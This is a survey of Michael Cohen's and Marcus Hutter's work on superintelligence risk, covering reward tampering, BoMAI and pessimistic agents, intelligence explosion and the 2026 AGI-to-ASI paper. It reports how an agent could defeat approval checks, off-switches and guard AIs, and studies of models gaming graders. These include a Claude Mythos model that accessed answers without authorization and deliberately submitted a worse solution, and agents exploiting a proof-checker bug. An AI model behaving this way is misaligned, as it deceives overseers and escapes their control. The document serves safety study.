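Cohen thinks the usual safeguards would fail against such an agent. If a person approves every action, the agent has to choose actions that look harmless, but any plan to gain power would already require that. An off-switch doesn't help once the agent has launched a helper program that carries on without it. If the AI systems guarding it also maximize reward, the agent can offer them maximum reward forever to stay out of its way.

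He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, assuming that someone deploys AGI by 2070. This is what remains after he subtracts the chances of four routes to survival: 20% for effective laws, 28% for a small group that stops everyone else, 3% for nearly universal caution, and 10% for the chance that every dangerous agent happens to violate an assumption of the 2022 argument. He chose numbers he considered optimistic and added them as if the routes never overlapped. They are still personal judgments, and the argument doesn't imply any of them.

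In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggested banning agents that make long-term plans using a lot of computing power and operate around people. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, drew on the argument to make the case for AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

### Whether training produces reward seekers

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but a trained neural network may not. Alignment researcher Alex Turner and others object that reward shapes a system during training without becoming its goal. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to dog breeding. A breeder who always picks the best performer in a litter gets better dogs, but none of the dogs learns about the selection, let alone tries to influence it.

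Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what raises the score and then do that. It must treat the score as evidence about its goal, and Cohen sees no practical difference between this and trying to maximize reward. He thinks an agent that has learned to do this in games would find that it works elsewhere too. He accepts that a system trained only on chess might just aim to win at chess, and he describes such a system as convinced that reward comes from winning.

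The objectors also point out that people mostly do not try to maximize their brain's reward signals. Cohen answers that people have inborn drives as well as learned ones, and he accuses his critics of treating the brain as a pure reinforcement learner. The accusation is unfair, since their account includes inborn reward circuits and learning by prediction. Cohen has a better answer to the similar point that evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them care about it directly. Evolution is slow and can select only on what has happened, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can train an agent on situations that have never occurred and correct such mistakes much faster.

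Still, the video game example shows only that a capable agent must understand where its reward comes from. A monk may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation, yet refuse it because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug. Likewise, an agent could use the score to learn what a game is about without wanting a faked score. Such an agent might nevertheless seize control of its reward to stop people from using that reward to change its goals. This is the goal protection Omohundro predicted, and it could be just as dangerous.

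The kind of agent that training produces is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that aims to satisfy the grader usually behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and the developers' intentions.

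They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy read documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

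The gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, while choices among the other three changed comparatively little. The method also correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained by the researchers to please.

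They also review signs of the same tendency in other models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

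These findings weaken the objection that reward never becomes a target, and Cohen would expect the rise during training. They do not establish that any model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, even if it tries to score well with the grader to protect some other goal. Their experiments cover coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training. Doing what a model believes the grader rewards is also very different from seizing the computer that runs the grader, so the last three assumptions remain untested.

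### Which hypothesis learning favors

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent has to learn about. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts that such an agent might never consider tampering. An agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to what it already knows.

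Under the universal prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, so we can calculate how much bias would be enough to deter the test. If the camera hypothesis took 10 bits more to describe than the box hypothesis, its probability would be about 0.1%, just too low to justify the test in the example with 1,000 rounds left. With a million rounds left, the gap would need to be 20 bits. Each doubling of the horizon requires about one more bit, so a fixed bias protects people only from agents that don't look too far ahead.

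Designers could try to build in a larger bias, a limited version of the dogmatic prior, which keeps AIXI from running experiments it should run. Cohen expects this to make the agent less capable, because an agent that dismisses one reasonable hypothesis without evidence will probably dismiss others. That is plausible for a general habit of dismissing hypotheses, but he doesn't prove that a bias about the source of reward alone would do the same damage.

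It isn't easy to teach the agent that faked rewards don't count, either. If people cover the camera several times during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This is slightly more complex than the original camera hypothesis and just as dangerous. Cohen thinks repeated tricks like this might eventually make the unwanted hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to find out whether they do.

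Replacing rewards with examples of human behavior leads to a similar ambiguity. An agent that infers people's goals from recordings of what they do might conclude that their goal was to get those recordings into its computer. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also rejects Everitt and colleagues' preferred remedy for false inputs, which was to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs. Cohen thinks this would require designers to supply an accurate model of the world by hand.

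### How much security is enough

The claim that the agent would use all available energy needs more support than the claim that it would tamper. Cohen argues that an agent 99.9999% sure of maximum reward for the next million years will still act to raise that to 99.99999%. The gain is less than one part in a million of its total reward, but a pure reward maximizer pursues any gain that doesn't lose it more reward elsewhere. Using energy reduces its reward only if it needs that energy to get reward.

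But acquiring resources also carries risk. Cohen argues that such an agent would not rebuild its own computer because, when reward is almost certain, untried actions become less attractive as they might go wrong. The same reasoning could stop the agent from building another layer of defenses. Whether it stops before people run out of energy depends on how the risks compare, which the six assumptions do not determine. In a 2024 keynote, Hutter reportedly presented the continued pursuit of resources as an unproven conjecture. Even an agent that stopped early might already have taken control away from people.

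### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and Hutter have also designed agents that violate one of the assumptions. A short horizon undermines Assumption 4, because a test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. With five rounds left, the agent in the example would cover the camera only if it gave the camera hypothesis a probability above 23%. But a short horizon alone may not be safe, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might break the clock that marks the end of the hour.

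Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back observations and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

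BoMAI learns from all past episodes but plans only for reward in the current one. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then the operator has given all the reward it was planning for, so power outside the room is useless to it. The design aims to make Assumption 5 false by leaving the agent no action that would let it take control of its reward from outside.

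The ambiguity about the source of reward returns in a new form, however. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. To make such hypotheses unlikely, Cohen and colleagues multiplied the prior weight of each hypothesis by

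$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the hypothesis needs to simulate events during an episode, and β lies between 0 and 1. Simulating the room and the outside world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. If β is 0.1, five extra cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 100,000.

The design has two guarantees. First, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. These episodes become rarer over time. Second, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually plan only with hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

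Both guarantees require that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The second also requires that no one tampers with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues did not prove this last condition. As partial support, they found that among the better programs on a public RL leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

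BoMAI would take far too much computation to run, and its safety guarantee applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it.

The design also limits what people can get from the agent. It can help them only through what the operator understands, and it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could safely fix such deception by trial and error. They take more seriously the possibility that BoMAI would threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator rewarded it, but the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

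### An agent that expects the worst

Mentors can also help an agent explore safely. Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about its environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable world will end up destroyed or incapacitated. The agent has to keep trying untested actions, some of which are traps.

In 2020 Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that leaves such experiments to a person. As Cohen explained to Hear This Idea, the agent keeps a set of the most plausible models of the world that fit its observations. It judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it and picks the plan whose worst case is best. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead.

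The pessimistic agent violates Assumption 2 because it doesn't value information in the usual way. In the camera example, honest work is worth 600 under both hypotheses, while the test is worth only 599.4 in the worst case. So the agent won't run the test as long as it considers the box hypothesis plausible, even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is far more likely.

Over time, the agent learns that the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it also avoids radically new actions, such as killing everyone, because at least one of its models predicts a bad result. This protection depends on a sufficiently wide set of models and on a mentor who acts safely. But the agent may also reject new strategies that would have worked. Cohen still expects it to outperform people by generalizing from what it has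 seen, though it is guaranteed only to match the mentor.

The original design is an idealization, like AIXI. RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, is a related but more practical agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. One neural network chooses actions to maximize reward, while another models the environment as unfavorably as the data allow. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be superhuman and safe. He would still prefer that developers avoid all these designs and build only imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and can request another demonstration when they are unsure.

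## Hutter's views on superintelligence, 2012 to 2026

Years before he worked on sealed and pessimistic agents, which are attempts to control a single machine, Hutter imagined a society of superintelligent machines and expected people to lose control of it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analyzed the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent successors. Hutter agreed with most of the analysis but thought Chalmers had avoided the basic question of what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

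### Faster or more intelligent

The best-known argument for an explosion, which goes back to Solomonoff, is about speed. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

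$$2+1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\cdots=4\text{ years}$$

after which speed would be infinite. Hutter expected physics to end the process before that point, but he thought that turning the planet into the best possible computers would be a vast change anyway.

Hutter argued that a speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing speed, need not produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level. He pictured a society of software agents, perhaps scanned human minds, in a simulated world like the online game Second Life. If the computers speed up everything in the simulation equally, the agents notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add more agents, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might.

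Speeding up the agents but not their surroundings gives them more time to think about each observation. That should improve their decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can conclude from the same information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, includes a blunter version of this objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who says that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

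The outsiders, ordinary people watching the simulation, would at first record events and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because, Hutter argues, an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data looks random. There could therefore be an explosion that neither they nor the people inside the simulation experienced as an intelligence explosion.

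### Inward and outward explosions

The danger to outsiders depends on where the computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers. Outsiders could watch this from a safe distance, much as they might watch a black hole. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter. Outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would probably have to flee. Since only the speed of light limits the expansion, it would eventually catch up with them.

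An inward explosion is harmless only if the insiders use only the matter they already have. Hutter gave no reason why they would, and his account of their goals suggests they wouldn't. The designers of the first AI systems could choose from many goals, he wrote, but "ultimately we will lose control", because those systems will build others. Insiders that want computing resources will acquire more of them and spread, while the rest die out. This differs from Omohundro's argument, in which an intelligent system protects its own goals, because resource seekers would take over the population even if every agent kept its original goal.

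Hutter expected such a world to be neither heaven nor hell for the insiders. They would limit their hostility only where that served their interests, much as countries now compete mostly through trade because modern war hurts both sides. He thought a more cooperative society was possible but might require a single powerful government, the end of privacy and severe limits on freedom.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers, called Hutter's reply the best apart from his own. But in *Hutter on Singularity* he doubted that outsiders' understanding would end at a sharp boundary, or that they would lose their land so soon. Farmers quickly displaced foragers from land that could be farmed, but industry doubled many times while farming kept using land. Hanson saw no reason to expect a machine economy to displace older uses of land quickly if land is not central to it either.

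This is less reassuring than it sounds. Hanson himself suggested that an economy of superhuman machines might double every month, and at that rate 60 doublings would take only five years. Industrial societies also had a reason to leave land to farmers, since their workers had to eat.

### A ceiling on intelligence

AIXI appears to rule out an unlimited intelligence explosion. No agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure, so intelligence has a maximum. Hutter used games to work out what this implies. In noughts and crosses, a program soon learns to play perfectly, and more speed cannot then improve its play. Searching every line to the end of the game would also give perfect play in chess, but this takes far too much computation, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

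Suppose that perfect play has intelligence *I* = 1, and that the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*. Progress is steady and ends at 1. Now measure the same programs by

$$\frac{1}{1-I}$$

The score is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. The two scales rank all programs in the same order, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether intelligence has exploded. Hutter found the first scale more natural, because a program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at *t*, and he did not think the rescaling described a real explosion.

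Hutter had two other reasons to think that a limit on intelligence might not matter in practice. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which one survives or transforms the universe, as a fraction of a second decides a race. People may also be so far below the limit that progress toward it would look like an explosion to them. Hutter thought this was probably the case, though he couldn't rule out that humans are already near the limit.

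Competition would push the insiders toward AIXI as far as their computing power allowed, so Hutter proposed studying AIXI to learn what their society would be like. He made a first attempt by guessing whether AIXI would take drugs, threaten its teachers or kill itself.

### The value of a copied life

Hutter expected people to value life less long before any intelligence explosion. Copying a simulated person would be as easy as copying a file, and people value life partly because it is hard to replace. He predicted that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free. People with backups might take up deadly hobbies, because they would lose only the time since their last backup. He suggested that it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or kill AI systems at will if they were abundant or had backups.

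In personal remarks at the end of the essay, Hutter says he believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious and that a mind keeps its identity when uploaded to a computer. His argument about copied minds therefore relies on the copies being replaceable, not on their lacking consciousness. But a backup does not undo the pain of an experiment, so the argument works better as a prediction of how people would treat copied minds than as a justification for treating them that way.

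Hutter declined to say which futures would be desirable, and he wondered whether evolutionary forces might be too strong for people to choose one. But he asked whether the long-term survival of at least one conscious species, not necessarily human, that appreciates the universe could be a universal value.

### Compression and language models

Hutter's best-known practical proposal is a prize for compressing text. In *Marcus Hutter*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he saw no difference between compression, prediction and understanding. The connection with prediction is exact. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability *p*, a compressor can store that symbol in about

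$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits. A symbol with a probability of one-half takes one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore give smaller files.

In 2006 Hutter offered a €50,000 prize for better compression of 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the prize to €500,000 and the amount of text to a gigabyte, and allowed ten times as much computing time, memory and disk space. Winners receive a larger share of the prize the more they improve on the previous result. Hutter hopes that a program will need to capture some of the knowledge in an encyclopedia to predict its text well.

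Training a language model minimizes the same quantity, the number of bits needed to encode the text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per symbol. Hutter pointed out in 2020 that researchers already ranked language systems by perplexity because it was a good though imperfect guide to the systems' performance on their tasks.

Genewein and colleagues use this link to connect AIXI with today's models. They cite 2024 work by Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and others for the claim that training a large network to predict could, in principle, reach universal prediction. A related 2026 paper by Genewein, Hutter and others supports treating training on internet text as universal compression with limited resources. A model with ten billion parameters saves space only when it compresses far more than a gigabyte of text. The model itself takes up several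 gigabytes, so adding it to a compressed copy of one gigabyte of Wikipedia would make the total larger than the original.

The link is weaker for other parts of AIXI, which is half prediction and half planning. Developers add some planning by training models with rewards or by building software that lets them search and act, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how close this comes to the ideal. AIXI also keeps learning from its entire history, while today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning reliably.

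Learning from other people's actions can also mislead a model, because a record of what an expert did may leave out what the expert knew. A model that imitates the expert's confident choice can then treat its own choice as evidence that it has the same knowledge. AIXI avoids this because it learns from the results of its own actions.

The results on reward tampering concern how an agent plans to get reward, so a model's skill at compression is not evidence about whether it would tamper. That skill does suggest that a model could supply the knowledge of the world that a tampering agent would need.

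### Safety in his interviews and talks

Fridman asked Hutter where an agent's rewards should come from. Hutter replied that the answer is easy for a game like chess, but that designers can make mistakes even with tasks that look simple. He gave the example of an elevator that loses reward for every minute people wait outside it. The elevator picks everyone up but never lets them out. If the designers also count time spent inside, the elevator may ignore people on the top floor, because fetching them would delay everyone else too much.

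Hutter suggested that people reward a household robot as they go along, as they might a child. He expected this to work reasonably well while the robot was less capable than a human, and to become critical at about the human level. He noted that parents find rewards work less well as children grow up. Two years later, he and Cohen made a stronger argument, in which an advanced agent takes over the source of its reward. Both arguments concern the danger of using rewards to control an agent once it becomes capable enough.

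Hutter also described an agent that needs no rewards from people. Laurent Orseau, who had studied the delusion box with Ring, designed a version of AIXI whose reward is the amount it learns about the world. An early version would have stared forever at the random noise on an untuned television, but a later one recognizes that the noise contains nothing to learn. Hutter called such an agent an optimal scientist and expected it to preserve itself, build helpers and perhaps explore space.

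Genewein and colleagues add that an agent of this kind should avoid irreversible changes and tend to cooperate, since sharing knowledge does not use it up. That is an advantage over ordinary reward maximizers, but the agent still needs energy and equipment, which others may want. Its goal also gives no weight to human welfare, so although it would have a reason to keep people alive while it could learn from them, it would have no reason to spare them a painful experiment.

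In November 2024 Hutter gave a keynote, "ASI Safety via AIXI", at the Australian AI Safety Forum. According to a condensed transcript in the forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he set aside economic and political risks and focused on systems as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. He presented AIXI as possibly the only model of such a system precise enough to prove things about its safety. His 2024 textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also has a chapter on safety.

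He had developed most of the remedies he listed with his students. They included optimizing less hard, removing the incentive to change goals, deferring to a mentor, planning only for short episodes, and using negative rewards so that a superhuman agent would prefer to shut down. Each addresses a different failure and has its own conditions, so a designer can't assume that combining the remedies also combines their guarantees. The next year Hutter questioned the interpretation of AIXI's mathematics behind the negative-reward remedy.

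He also spoke about keeping the agents themselves safe, partly because they might become conscious and deserve moral consideration. In 2012 he had considered whether people might come to regard AI lives as disposable.

### A society without jobs

Hutter returned to the effects on society in his 2026 book *Job-Less Utopia*. He argues that AGI and robots will eventually do nearly all work, and that governments can tax the increased output to pay everyone a basic income. The Amazon description, which appears in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, mentions a three-phase plan whose triggers would be written into law by governments before automation reached those triggers. It also predicts that democracies will move toward redistribution as displaced workers become a majority of voters.

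In his review of *Job-Less Utopia*, Fernando Borretti accepts most of its economics but not its politics. Hutter concedes in the book that workers lose the power to strike once nobody needs their labor, and that autonomous weapons would make a revolt easier to suppress. Borretti asks why people who are economically useless, disarmed and under surveillance would keep any political power. He also thinks Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the book. Hutter credits Claude with editing it and says he reviewed, revised and approved everything.

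The objection applies to machines as well as rulers. A government can tax what machines produce only while it controls the machines, and in 2012 Hutter expected people to lose that control.

Hutter gave neither a probability of an AI catastrophe nor a date for AGI in the 2012 essay or the 2020 interview. In the essay he wrote only that this century "may witness" a technological explosion. In the 2018 survey, he, Everitt and Lea called it a "distinct possibility" that AGI would arrive within a few decades and quickly surpass people. His most direct regulatory proposal, made with Cohen, is a ban on powerful long-term planners that operate around people. In 2012 he thought preventing AI research would be very difficult but not impossible, and he did not discuss whether governments should try.

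### From AGI to ASI

*From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, has 14 authors, so its conclusions are not Hutter's alone. Genewein and colleagues place Hutter's AIXI at the top of a scale of intelligence, a point that real systems can move toward but never reach. They describe AGI as roughly as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

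They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate together:

- developers keep scaling up computing power, models and data;
- researchers find a fundamentally better method;
- large groups of AGI systems become superintelligent together;
- AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so again.

Two of these routes depart from the 2012 essay. Hutter had thought an intelligence explosion implausible without more computing power, even if algorithms improved. Genewein and colleagues count better algorithms as a form of growth in computing power. They estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply computing power, counted this way, by ten billion.

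Hutter had also been unsure whether adding more agents would make a society more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of fast AGI systems would amount to ASI, even if none was individually superhuman, but they don't know which tasks such groups could divide effectively.

They take the obstacles more seriously than Hutter did in 2012, when he set most of them aside for the sake of argument. Developers may run out of good data, money or energy, or today's neural networks may prove inadequate. Research also gets harder as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI could do the research, and the number of AI researchers grew tenfold each year, there would be 18 times as many in about 15 months, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

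Another possible obstacle is that models trained on human writing may be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could work out general relativity. They argue that large groups of such models might still become superintelligent.

The obstacle closest to Hutter's work on reward is evaluation. A system can't improve reliably unless something measures whether it has improved, and people may be unable to judge superhuman work. In one 2026 experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI monitors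 with the power to stop cheating could help, provided the agents they monitor can't win them over. There is reason to doubt that this would work against much more capable systems, because Cohen argues that an agent could offer its guards maximum reward forever.

In 2012, Hutter's default scenario was a society of insiders in a simulated world. That is now one of three possibilities, along with a few huge collectives of nearly identical agents and a market of very different ones. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to level off well before it becomes infinite, though they can't say when.

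In 2012 Hutter thought that people's unwillingness to create an intelligence explosion was the most likely thing to prevent one, though he did not think even that was very likely. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as an obstacle and think a serious accident could make it politically possible. But they warn that economic and military competition could override it, and they call coordinated international rules "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".
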